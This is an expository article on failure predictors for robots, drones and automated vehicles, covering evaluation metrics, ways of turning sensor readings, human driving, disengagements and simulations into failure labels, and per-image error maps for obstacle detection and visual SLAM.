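# Models that learn to predict a controller's own errors

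## What a failure predictor is and where the idea came from

A failure predictor is a model that estimates whether another system is making or is about to make a mistake. Engineers train it on that system's past errors, so that its output rises in situations where the system tends to fail. Failure predictors matter most for robots, drones and automated vehicles, whose software turns camera images into movements and can fail without any outward sign.

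A small drone can fly between trees using a single forward camera. Its perception software estimates the distance to the trunks from the images, and a planner picks a path through the gaps. When strong light over-exposes an image, the software still produces a distance map, and the planner treats it like any other. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, gave such a drone a second model that took in the same camera images and output a number between 0 and 1. Whenever the number passed 0.5, as it did for some over-exposed frames, the drone dropped its planned path for a few seconds of emergency manoeuvres. The second model indicates, before the planner acts, that the distance map is probably unreliable, but it does not improve the map.

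### Scores, thresholds and alarms

The controller is the system being monitored. In the drone it is the perception software; elsewhere it may be a driving model or a robot policy, which is a learned program that turns sensor readings into movements. We can write the controller as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. The failure predictor is a separate function *g* that returns a score *s = g(x)*, and the machine raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold its engineers have set. Some predictors also use the controller's output or internal values.

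Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) describe the basic training recipe in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. They run the controller on *N* inputs, record for each input *x*ᵢ a number *y*ᵢ that measures how well the controller did, and train an ordinary learning algorithm to predict *y*ᵢ from *x*ᵢ. The result is a classifier if *y*ᵢ is a yes-or-no value, and a regression model if it is a quantity, such as the share of pixels the controller labelled correctly. After training, this kind of predictor needs only the input, so a robot can discard a bad image before running the controller on it.

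Zhang and colleagues considered the objection that if a second model can learn to tell when the controller is wrong, the same data could be used to correct the controller. Their best reply concerns controllers with a huge number of possible outputs. An engineer who knows that a map of labelled pixels is wrong, for example, still knows very little about what the right map would be. They add that the predictor may use features of the whole image that the controller, working patch by patch, cannot easily use. The first reply looks weaker for a controller with only two possible answers, because ruling out one leaves only the other. In that case, they argue, the predictor picks out inputs that cannot support either answer, such as a grey-scale photograph when the question is whether an object is red.

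A failure predictor can be right or wrong both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Suppose engineers check ten frames after a flight and find that the perception software erred on four of them. The predictor had given those four frames scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six good frames scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 sorts the frames as follows.

| | Alarm | Silence |
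|---|---|---|
| Controller errs | 3 caught failures | 1 missed failure |
| Controller does well | 1 false alarm | 5 correct silences |

The miss rate is the share of failures that raise no alarm, here one in four. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that raise an alarm, here one in six. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 catches all four failures but adds a second false alarm. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because one good frame scored 0.65, higher than two of the failures.

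Researchers often summarize a predictor's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The ten frames make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failure and one success, and the failure scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

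AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all ten scores by ten leaves it at 0.875, but no score then reaches the 0.5 threshold, so the drone gets no warnings. A good AUROC in a new place therefore doesn't prove that the old threshold still works there. AUROC also ignores how rare failures are and how serious they are.

Zhang and colleagues focused instead on the penalty for mistakes. They gave a vision system one point for a right answer, took away half a point for a wrong one, and gave nothing when it declined to answer. They then varied the penalty to see when their failure predictor helped. On one task it helped for any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points, but on another only between 0.41 and 0.67. Below such a range the system does best by always answering, and above it by always declining.

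### Confidence, novelty and learned failure prediction

Many controllers already output a number that looks like a failure score. A classifier usually attaches a probability to the category it picks, but this measure of its own confidence can be badly wrong when a robot needs it. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) trained seven kinds of classifier to tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries, with 200 examples of each. All seven classified 400 new examples without error. The researchers then tested them on kinds of sign that were not in the training data, such as "keep left" and "yield". Neither category was right for these signs, so a sound classifier should have given each a probability near 50%.

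They measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where the base of the logarithm is the number of categories. It runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. Across five unseen signs, with forty random draws of data for each, LogitBoost averaged between 0.01 and 0.06. With two categories, an entropy of 0.06 means a probability above 99 per cent for one of them. Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many possible dividing lines between the categories instead of settling on one as LogitBoost does, averaged between 0.54 and 0.93. The perfect scores on familiar signs had not revealed this difference.

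A classifier's confident mistakes matter because robots use its probabilities to choose actions. In the standard rule that Grimmett and colleagues use, the robot weighs the loss from each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the smallest expected loss. Suppose the loss from hitting a pedestrian is a hundred times the loss from a needless stop. The robot drives on only if the probability of a pedestrian is below 1/101, or about one per cent. If the classifier gives a probability of half a per cent to a pedestrian who is really there, the robot drives on. Grimmett and colleagues argue that adjusting the losses cannot fix this, because the probabilities themselves are wrong.

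A novelty detector instead measures how far an input lies from reference data, usually the controller's training data, and it needs no examples of failure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) separated novelty from error in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They defined the scope of a controller *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct, *D*_f = {*x* : *f(x)* = Ω(*x*)}, where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm for every input outside that set and for none inside it. The in-distribution domain is the set of inputs that come from the same source as the training data, so its definition does not depend on *f*. If engineers replace the controller with a better one trained on the same data, the perfect error monitor changes but the perfect novelty detector does not.

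Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference between detecting novelty and predicting errors with an image classifier that gets 93.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs right. They brightened the photographs step by step, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent. The classifier still recognised one heavily washed-out cat, and it got an unaltered photograph of a frog wrong. A perfect novelty detector would reject the cat and accept the frog. At a milder setting, where accuracy was 80.4 per cent, a detector that treated every brightened image as novel would discard about four right answers for each wrong one it stopped. It would also miss the errors on ordinary photographs, about six in every hundred.

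According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent robot policies can often cope with brief, mild departures from their training data. *PREFAIL* (2026) criticizes existing novelty-based detectors because they tend to flag an attempt as a failure early on.

A failure predictor in the strict sense learns from the controller's own errors. Each training label records whether that controller succeeded or failed on a given input, so the frog is labeled a failure and the cat a success. This requires recorded errors, which neither a confidence score nor a novelty detector needs.

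Whether a learned failure predictor is worth using depends on the task and the controller. On ordinary test images, Zhang and colleagues found that the controller's own confidence often gave the better warning, and that a simple sum of the two scores improved on both. But the learned predictor beat confidence on most of four datasets when classifiers of visual attributes, such as whether a person wears sunglasses, had to work on categories absent from their training. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores, learned scores and closeness to the training data across image classifiers. The simplest method, using the probability that the classifier attaches to its answer, performed best overall, so a learned predictor is not always the better choice. This result is hard to apply to controllers that produce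 no such probability. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could find no natural confidence measure for software that estimates a camera's focal length or rotation.

Researchers still use the vocabulary loosely, which makes the literature harder to read. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions set by the designers, monitors that check for departures from the training data, and monitors that check for misbehaviour of the model itself. The same technique can often serve either of the last two purposes, with only the aim and the test differing. A monitor may therefore be judged by the errors it catches even though its training included no examples of errors. This is true of the monitors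 that Guérin and colleagues tested, which were built using only the classifier's own training data.

### From robot introspection to robot policies

Roboticists reached the idea under the name introspection, meaning a system's ability to estimate its own reliability. Daftry and colleagues credit Aaron Morris with bringing the concept into robotics, but the phrase is a little older. In *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models*, Fox, Ghallab and colleagues (2006) used sensor data from a robot navigating indoors to fit a statistical model of the states it passed through and the probability of moving between them. In their invented example, a robot positioning itself to pick up an object has a 0.2 chance of knocking into it. They suggested that such a model could warn of an unwanted state in time to avoid it. The model learned the robot's usual behaviour without any labelled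 errors.

Morris's doctoral thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), was about robots that map mines and tunnels. It dealt with a robot's uncertainty about its own condition when hardware fails or the software relies on false assumptions. Morris considered perception of the surroundings a well-understood problem and built a framework for self-assessment, which models and monitors the robot's own computational state. Grimmett and colleagues, in a 2013 conference paper and a fuller 2015 article, narrowed the question to perception and asked whether a classifier's probability shows when it is wrong. They tried to address the problem through the choice of classifier.

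Zhang and colleagues trained a second model alongside the controller, without changing the controller itself. They fed the same fourteen generic image features to a standard learning algorithm for three quite different vision tasks. In the same year, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, grouped a vision system's mistakes by describable attributes of the images, producing a "specification sheet" that lay people could follow. Daftry and colleagues then replaced the hand-built features with a neural network and used the resulting system on an aircraft. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe how Gurău and colleagues later added the robot's location, so that the predictor could use a record of earlier failures in the same environment. Rabiee and Biswas also identify a weakness of all these methods, which is that they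 needed enough labelled failures before deployment.

The perception software of 2014 could be checked against a right answer for each image. A present-day robot policy produces a stream of movements, and the outcome often becomes clear only at the end of the episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides these policies' failures into erratic behaviour, which may knock things over within moments, and smooth, consistent motion that gets no nearer to the goal, which shows only over a longer stretch. Some monitors for these policies need no failure data, and the one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* needs only a few successful attempts.

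That choice goes back to a disagreement about scope in the early papers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that rejecting unfamiliar inputs was a separate problem from theirs, which was "familiar but difficult instances". Daftry and colleagues claimed that their drone's failure predictor handled both. During one flight it raised the alarm over open ground, a scene it had not met before. But the drone had no reference measurements in the air, so nobody could check whether the distance map was wrong. The network may have learned something general about when distance estimation fails, or it may have given an arbitrary score to an image unlike any in its training. The flight therefore leaves open whether a score learned from past failures carries any information about conditions that produced none of them.

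## How past errors are turned into training labels

Failure labels, which record a controller's errors for training, can be hard to get, as the drone's alarm over open ground showed. To make them, engineers need a source that gives a better answer than the controller did. They have used five such sources, and each misses some failures.

| Source of the label | What counts as a failure | What it costs | Failures it cannot record |
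|---|---|---|---|
| A better sensor run in parallel | The controller's estimate is too far from the sensor's reading | An extra sensor during data collection | Bad decisions based on good estimates; errors the sensor shares |
| A human driver's actions | The model's steering or speed differs too much from the human's | Recordings of ordinary driving | Trouble the model would meet on a path of its own |
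| Disengagements | A person takes over, or the automation hands over | Supervised test drives | Errors that nobody noticed |
| The outcome of an episode | The robot does not complete the task | A full run, an outcome check and a reset for each label | The moment of the error; errors the robot recovered from |
| A simulator | A measured quantity crosses a set limit | Building the simulator, then computing time | Failures whose causes the simulator leaves out |

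### Sensors, simulators and whole episodes

The most direct way to label errors is to compare a system's estimates with readings from a better sensor. Daftry and colleagues, for example, used stereo cameras to check their drone's distance estimates. This measures the error in every frame, but only for one component, and a vehicle can fail even when each component works tolerably well. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes such failures in simulator tests of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with public code. In one example, neither the perception software nor the planner failed catastrophically, and the problem was how the two worked together. A check of the perception software against a reference sensor might well have passed every frame.

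A simulator holds the exact position of every vehicle, so researchers can define failure for the whole system. The OpenPilot study counted a failure when the time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to meet at their present speeds, fell below 0.1 seconds. Once the simulator exists, producing another thousand labels takes little effort, but the labels cover only the weather, roads and drivers that its makers modelled. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, warn that improvements in simulated driving may not fully carry over to real vehicles, and the same may be true of simulated labels.

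The usual label for a robot arm is the outcome of the episode, so each label requires a complete attempt, a reliable check of the result and a reset of the scene. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that misses a mug, gets help from a person operating it remotely, and then finishes the task alone. A record that holds only the final outcome would count the miss as part of a success. The survey recommends storing the stretches the robot controlled separately from those the person controlled, along with the movement the robot proposed and the one it carried out. When an episode fails, the label also marks the early movements as failures, though they may have been good.

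The labels also depend on how success is defined. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested driving models in a simulated town and measured how far each got towards its goal and how many kilometres it drove between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.44 across the models, so a label based on progress along the route would mark many drives differently from one based on infractions.

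### Labels from disagreement with a human driver

Recordings of people driving are plentiful, and the driver's action at each moment can serve as the correct answer. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built their labels from such recordings in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a neural network to predict a car's steering-wheel angle and speed from four video frames and the car's recent steering and speed, then compared its predictions with the driver's actions four times a second.

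Let *A*ₜ and *S*ₜ be the human's steering angle and speed at time *t*, and let *Â*ₜ and *Ŝ*ₜ be the model's predictions. With thresholds *T*ₐ for steering and *T*ₛ for speed, the model fails at time *t* if either error is too large:

*g*ₜ = 1 if |*A*ₜ − *Â*ₜ| ≥ *T*ₐ or |*S*ₜ − *Ŝ*ₜ| ≥ *T*ₛ, and *g*ₜ = 0 otherwise.

A label for the present moment alone would give a driver no time to react. Hecker and colleagues therefore joined the present moment and the next eight, which cover two seconds, by a logical OR:

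*G*ₜ = *g*ₜ ∨ *g*ₜ₊₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₜ₊₈.

The label *G*ₜ is 1, or "hazardous", if the model fails at any of these nine moments, and 0, or "safe", if it fails at none. Suppose the threshold is 7 degrees, the human turns the wheel to 12 degrees and the model predicts 4. This single 8-degree error makes nine labels hazardous, from two seconds before the error up to the error itself. The predictor learns to raise its score before the error, but hazardous labels also become much more common than errors. If 5 per cent of moments were errors, scattered independently, about 37 per cent of the labels would be hazardous. Real errors come in runs, so the true share would lie between 5 and 37 per cent.

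The data were about 150,000 sequences from a car-mounted camera in Switzerland. Hecker and colleagues split them into three equal sets. They trained the driving model on the first set and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The separate training sets matter because a network fits examples it has trained on better than new ones. The driving model would have made few errors on the first set, so a predictor trained on those results would have learned to treat difficult scenes as safe. The drawback is that each model trains on only a third of the data.

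The failure predictor had the same design as the driving model, except that its last layers classified scenes as safe or hazardous. The researchers trained one predictor for each of three pairs of thresholds. To test the predictors, they assumed a human would drive for a fixed share of the time, in the scenes with the highest failure scores. They compared this with handing over the same share of driving at regular intervals. These are the gains in safety over regular handovers for three of the seven shares they tested.

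| Share of manual driving | 5° and 2 km/h | 7° and 3 km/h | 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The predictor also did better than a method that handed over control whenever the driving model was uncertain. The researchers measured this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its outputs varied.

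Hecker and colleagues do not give a formula for the gain, but their figures make sense as a comparison of the failures missed. At 25 per cent manual driving, regular handovers miss about 75 per cent of failures. On this reading, the predictor misses about 63 per cent under the strictest definition and 30 per cent under the loosest. The gain cannot be in the number of failures caught, because regular handovers for 40 per cent of the time would catch about 40 per cent of failures, and 349.9 per cent more than that would be 180 per cent of them.

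Hecker and colleagues suggest that the definition makes so much difference because noise in the recorded steering and speed has too much influence when the thresholds are tight. Their driving model was off by 3.66 degrees on average, not far below the strictest limit of 5, so small wobbles of the human driver's hands could turn a safe label into a hazardous one. A predictor could not anticipate those wobbles from camera images.

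The loose definition also produces larger gains for purely arithmetic reasons. Suppose 60 per cent of moments are hazardous under a strict definition and 30 per cent under a loose one, and a perfect predictor may hand over 25 per cent of the driving. Under the strict definition it leaves 35 of the 60 failures, or 58 per cent, for a gain of about 29 per cent over regular handovers. Under the loose one it leaves 5 of 30, or 17 per cent, for a gain of 350 per cent. Because the gain changes this much even when the predictor is perfect in both cases, the three columns do not show how much better one predictor is than another, and a single gain quoted without its thresholds is not very informative.

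A human drove the car throughout, so these are calculated gains in agreement with a human driver. Nobody counted collisions or tested whether a driver could respond to an alarm in time.

### When differing from the human is not an error

Hecker and colleagues found that their driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about the route. If the human turns left and the model expects to go straight, the label is hazardous, even though both choices may be safe. A warning there has some use, since a car that does not know its destination needs help. But the predictor has then learned where routes divide rather than where the car is in danger.

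Codevilla and colleagues measured how well a model's agreement with an expert driver reflects its driving ability. They trained 45 models with different data, designs and training methods, and tested them in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from training, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The first made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which had little effect on its average error over the whole drive.

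A threshold would have caught that brief mistake, but a fixed threshold treats a five-degree error on a straight road the same as one in a sharp bend. When Codevilla and colleagues made the threshold proportional to the expert's steering angle, the correlation rose to 0.64. This measure identified the best-driving model in ten of twelve comparisons, while squared error did so in six. This evidence bears only indirectly on moment-by-moment labels, because it concerns averages over whole drives.

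Their other remedy was to add side cameras and deliberate disturbances to the data, so that the test images included views away from the expert's path. The correlation then reached 0.77. This points to a gap in labels from human driving. The model never steers during the recordings, so they do not include failures that build up from its own small errors, such as drifting towards the kerb, or its attempts to recover.

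### Disengagements

A disengagement happens when the model is driving and a human takes over, or the automation hands over control. California has long required companies that test automated cars to report these events. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the state's definition covers failures of the technology and situations in which the test driver must take control to operate safely. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the car's own systems start, from active ones, which the driver starts when the car has detected no problem.

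*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used such events as labels, taking sensor data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement in three months of driving by BMW research vehicles. Hofbauer's *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a later data set of more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives. A carmaker with a test fleet gets these labels at almost no extra cost, because every critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example, as Kuhn says in the Technical University of Munich press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. For everyone else they were hard to get, and the researchers knew of no public data.

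Many takeovers have nothing to do with an error. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. They kept only 6,206, about 38 per cent, after removing planned turns and lane changes, stops at lights and signs, and unclear cases. They were studying drivers, and a failure predictor might need some of the discarded clips, since drivers should be warned if a system cannot stop for a red light. But a predictor trained on all 16,446 would partly learn to recognise when people want to turn.

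An earlier study, *Arguing Machines* (2017), used 6,500 disengagements from 420 hours of driving with Tesla's Autopilot, or about one every four minutes. It treated each takeover as a sign that the driver was uncomfortable, which is a much weaker condition than being in danger.

A takeover can also hide the outcome that the label should record. If a test driver brakes because a collision looks likely, nobody learns whether the car would have braked in time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which runs automated taxis, tried to fill in these missing outcomes by simulation. Waymo starts the same software version from the car's position and speed at the takeover and simulates the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, Waymo runs the scene again with a model of how that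 person would have reacted.

Waymo's simulations produced no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements. Waymo counts every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, and only a tiny share of these were for safety reasons, so the figure doesn't show that safety drivers' interventions are nearly always unnecessary. Over 6.1 million miles with an operator and 65,000 without one, the company counted 47 contacts, of which 29 were simulated, so a list of real collisions would have left out more than half. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, because the results depend on the model of human reactions.

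Zhao and colleagues also describe dangerous situations that lead to no disengagement because neither the car nor the driver notices them and they end well by luck. They expect supervision to change as the car improves, since a driver who trusts the car may pay less attention and hesitate to intervene. Takeovers can then become rarer for reasons unrelated to the car's errors. *Physical AI* likewise notes that fewer interventions on a robot are not an improvement if failures increase.

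A fixed rule can replace a driver's changing judgement. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert driving program runs alongside the controller and takes over whenever a preset condition for following, collision or restart is met. The takeovers give consistent labels, but only for the kinds of failure that the researchers wrote into the conditions.

The time of a disengagement is uncertain too. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system logged the disengagement. A predictor that receives vehicle data up to the logged moment may therefore learn to detect the driver's braking, which is useless as a warning. Engineers must also choose how far back the failure label reaches. Ren and colleagues, who worked with 11,162 takeovers on Chinese roads, treated the six seconds before each one as suspect, while Kuhn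 and colleagues used up to ten. Some takeovers were unnecessary and others came too late, so Ren and colleagues didn't assume that the driving in those seconds was wrong. When they used the recordings to retrain the driving model, they replaced the recorded path only if a scoring model rated another path clearly higher.

### Sorting takeovers by cause

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to automatically separate takeovers caused by the driving policy from the rest. A generative model, trained on the policy's past experience, predicts 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position has a probability under 0.01 per cent according to the model, the method marks that moment as outside the policy's experience. It searches the whole recording before the takeover and treats the earliest such moment as the start of the reason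 for the disengagement. If there is none, the method classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

Searching backwards from the takeover for an earlier starting point seems worthwhile. The policy hardly improved when the researchers retrained it on scenes that began at the takeover, because the cause usually lay earlier. When they used the starting points found by the method, the retrained policy passed 82 per cent of test cases with crossing pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 55 per cent for a policy trained on plain replays.

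The evidence for the sorting itself is weaker. Zhou and colleagues took 2,400 frames of normal driving, treated each as a casual takeover, and found that the method classed 92.5 per cent of them correctly. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away raised this to 99.7 per cent. To test takeovers with other causes, they placed litter on simulated roads and had a program stop the car for it. The method correctly found that the policy was not at fault in 94.7 per cent of 600 frames. Both groups are stand-ins, since no real driver had intervened casually in any of these frames. Both rates measure how often the method correctly dismisses a case, so they don't show how often it would discard a genuine failure.

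That second kind of mistake seems likely because the method looks only for unfamiliar behaviour by other road users. If a policy mishandled a familiar but difficult junction, the method would not find it at fault. Guérin and colleagues' argument that novelty and error are different applies here, because a predictor trained on these labels would miss the same errors as a novelty detector.

Disengagement reports may matter less in future. California doesn't require them for cars operating under deployment permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed replacing them with measures that describe safety-relevant events more precisely. The DMV announced the adoption of new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies must now supply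 data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events could also serve as labels, and they depend less on how a safety driver felt at the time.

### Too few failures

Even a noisy source may yield few examples. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* gives a rate of about 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles for the company Pony AI. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one disengagement about every 167 hours. If the ten seconds before each disengagement count as failure, they make up one second in 60,000. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and ordinary training pushes a model towards this behaviour because it rewards being right on average.

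The common remedy is to show the model failures more often than they occur. *LaND* (2020), which trained a robot to navigate from disengagements, built each training batch so that half of its sequences ended in a disengagement. Its predictor estimates the chance of a disengagement at each step of a planned series of actions, so it needs sequences of equal length. Because a takeover cuts the recording short, the researchers filled the missing steps with randomly chosen actions and labelled them as disengagements too. This assumes that no action after the takeover would have got the robot out of trouble, which is doubtful if the human stepped in for no good reason.

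Rebalancing changes what the score means. Let π be the true share of failures, and suppose a model trained on half failures and half successes gives a score *s*. If it was well calibrated on that mixture, the real probability of failure is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*)).

If one case in a hundred is a failure, a score of 0.9 from a model trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures corresponds to a probability of only about 8 per cent. Correcting the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who reads the raw score as a probability will expect far too many failures. Repeating examples also doesn't add new kinds of failure. If a fleet has recorded twelve takeovers in snow, a rebalanced batch shows the same twelve more often. This limit applies to the BMW system, which, according to the TUM press release, can recognise a critical situation only if the fleet has met such situations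 before.

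## Predicting errors from the sensor input alone

Once failure labels have been collected, the simplest failure predictor to train is one that receives only the controller's sensor data. It estimates how hard an image is for that particular controller. Like the predictor of Zhang and colleagues, it can warn before the controller runs, because it does not use the depth map, detection or steering command that the controller computes. The drone predictor of Daftry and colleagues has this design.

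### One score for each camera frame

The drone's predictor contains two neural networks. One takes a single video frame. The other takes the optical flow over several frames, meaning the distance and direction that each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. The flow shows sharp turns, which often spoil this drone's depth estimates but may not be apparent in a single frame. Another layer combines the features from both networks into one list of numbers. A support vector machine, a standard learning method, then computes the failure score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

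The training target measures how well the depth map serves the drone's task. The planner uses the map to classify each path in a library of 78 candidates, all five metres long, as safe or likely to end in a collision. During data collection, the researchers classified the same paths with the more accurate map from the stereo cameras. The target *y* is the share of paths for which the two classifications match. If 70 of the 78 match, *y* is 0.90. A wrong depth for a distant treetop doesn't lower *y* because it doesn't change how any path is classified. But all paths count equally, so a frame with one misclassified path has a target of 0.99, even if that is the path the drone is about to take.

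Daftry and colleagues collected 60,000 images with stereo depth in forests of varying density, in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The cameras recorded 20 frames a second, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical, and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set. They therefore split the data into unbroken sequences, which they considered more realistic for a robot. Because the data set was small for networks of this size, they first trained the frame network on a large collection of labelled photographs and the flow network on almost 20,000 video clips of human actions.

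Daftry and colleagues then measured how much the depth error falls when the drone refuses to use the images with the worst scores. They sorted the test images by score, discarded a share from the unreliable end, and averaged the depth error over the rest. Repeating this for every share gives a curve. Suppose five images have errors of 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 6 metres, an average of 2. A perfect predictor discards the image with the 6-metre error first, and the average falls to 1. A predictor that wrongly discards the one with the 1.5-metre error raises the average to about 2.1, and random rejection leaves it at 2 on average. Unlike AUROC, this curve reflects the size of each error. The paper calls the horizontal axis the "failure rate" and defines it as the share of images rejected, but in the calculation it describes, the axis is the share kept.

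The predictor did much better than random rejection and better than the depth software's own measure of uncertainty, the variance of its depth estimates averaged over all pixels. The researchers repeated the test with two other ways of estimating depth, a neural network and a non-linear regression. The regression made the largest errors of the three. Its variance was hardly better than chance at picking out the bad images, but the learned predictor still worked well.

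By contrast, Jaeger and colleagues found that a classifier's own probability is usually the best warning. Rabiee and Biswas offer an explanation that may apply here. Standard uncertainty formulas for such geometric software assume that it has matched the right points between images, so they can give a small uncertainty even when it has matched the wrong ones. The comparison also covers only one simple confidence measure, and an average over the whole image can hide a bad patch.

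In the flight tests, the drone's emergency manoeuvre was to fly straight paths in several directions within the plane of the camera image for three seconds. These paths avoid rotation and change the view in case strong light has over-exposed it. A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed inevitable. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average between interventions, or about eleven minutes. This was significantly further than without the predictor, and the difference was larger where the trees stood closer together. The gain may come partly from the manoeuvres, which might help even at random moments, and the tests did not separate their effect from the predictor's.

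The evidence on which situations set off the alarms is only qualitative. Daftry and colleagues picked out three kinds of situation from one flight: over-exposed frames, sharp rotations and the unfamiliar open ground. The alarms for over-exposure and rotation match known weaknesses of the depth software, but nobody could count the false alarms or missed failures in flight.

### Which part of the image, and which kind of error

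A single score for the whole frame is of little use to a planner, because a robot can often drive safely past a puddle whose reflection causes errors. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) introduced a predictor that marks the parts of an image where errors are likely and estimates what kind they will be. The controller is an obstacle detector for a small wheeled robot with two cameras. For each point on a grid on the ground ahead, the detector decides whether the space within 10 centimetres is free.

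The labels came from a Kinect, a depth camera used to check the same points for obstacles. If the two disagree, the detector has either reported an obstacle that isn't there (a false positive), which causes a needless detour, or missed a real one (a false negative), which can cause a collision. The program cuts out the 100-by-100-pixel patch of the camera image around each point and stores it with its label. Someone steered the robot with a joystick for 1.4 kilometres, which produced about 6 million patches without any labelling by hand.

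A neural network trained on these patches estimates the probability of four outcomes: the two kinds of error, a correctly detected obstacle and correctly detected free space. Applying it to overlapping patches produces a map of each probability across the image. The program also runs each patch through the network twenty times, with random parts switched off, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of the network's uncertainty. Hecker and colleagues used the same technique as a comparison. The predictor was right about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the four outcomes. Discarding the 30 per cent of cases with the highest uncertainty raised its accuracy above 96 per cent. This removed about the same share of each outcome, so the improvement didn't come from discarding mainly the failures.

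Rabiee and Biswas also used the predictor to find out why the detector fails. They grouped the more confident half of the predicted errors by the network's internal features and found two groups they had not specified in advance, one of reflections and glare and the other of dark strips at the foot of walls. They then trained a second predictor for a different obstacle detector. In one scene, a reflection on floor tiles caused errors in both detectors, but only the original one missed a plain wall, and the two predictors' outputs differed accordingly. The researchers offer this scene only as an illustration and give no error rates for the second predictor.

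The labels cover only the conditions in which the Kinect works. Sunlight interferes with its infrared camera, so the outdoor data came from times without much sun. Bright sun also often over-exposes images, so the method collects the fewest labels in one of the conditions where they are most needed. A laser scanner would largely remove this problem but costs more. Only a few robots would need one, because Rabiee and Biswas propose training the predictor on data from those robots and using it across the whole fleet.

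### Predicted errors as weights

A warning can also improve the controller's output if the controller combines many measurements of varying quality. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) software, for example, picks out distinctive points in the camera image, called features, and matches them from frame to frame. It uses their movement to work out the camera's path and a three-dimensional map of the points. It normally assumes that every feature is subject to the same random error, but this is untrue of features on reflections, moving people or the robot's own shadow. In *IV-SLAM*, Rabiee and Biswas (2020) trained a network to predict the error at each place in the image.

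The labels rely on consistency over time. Once the software has placed a point on its map, it can calculate where that point should appear in the current image. If the feature appears at *z* and the calculated position is *ẑ*, the reprojection error is ε = *z* − *ẑ*. A large error suggests a wrong match or a moving object. The software calculates this error for every matched feature, adjusts it for image scale, and interpolates between features to get a complete error map for the frame. The network learns to produce such a map from the image alone, with values *c* between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable).

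This method is partly circular, because *ẑ* depends on the software's own estimate of the camera's position. If most of the features in a frame are bad, that estimate is wrong and the errors no longer show which features are at fault. So Rabiee and Biswas compare the estimate with a position from a laser scanner and discard the frame if the two differ too much. The training data therefore leave out frames where tracking had gone badly wrong.

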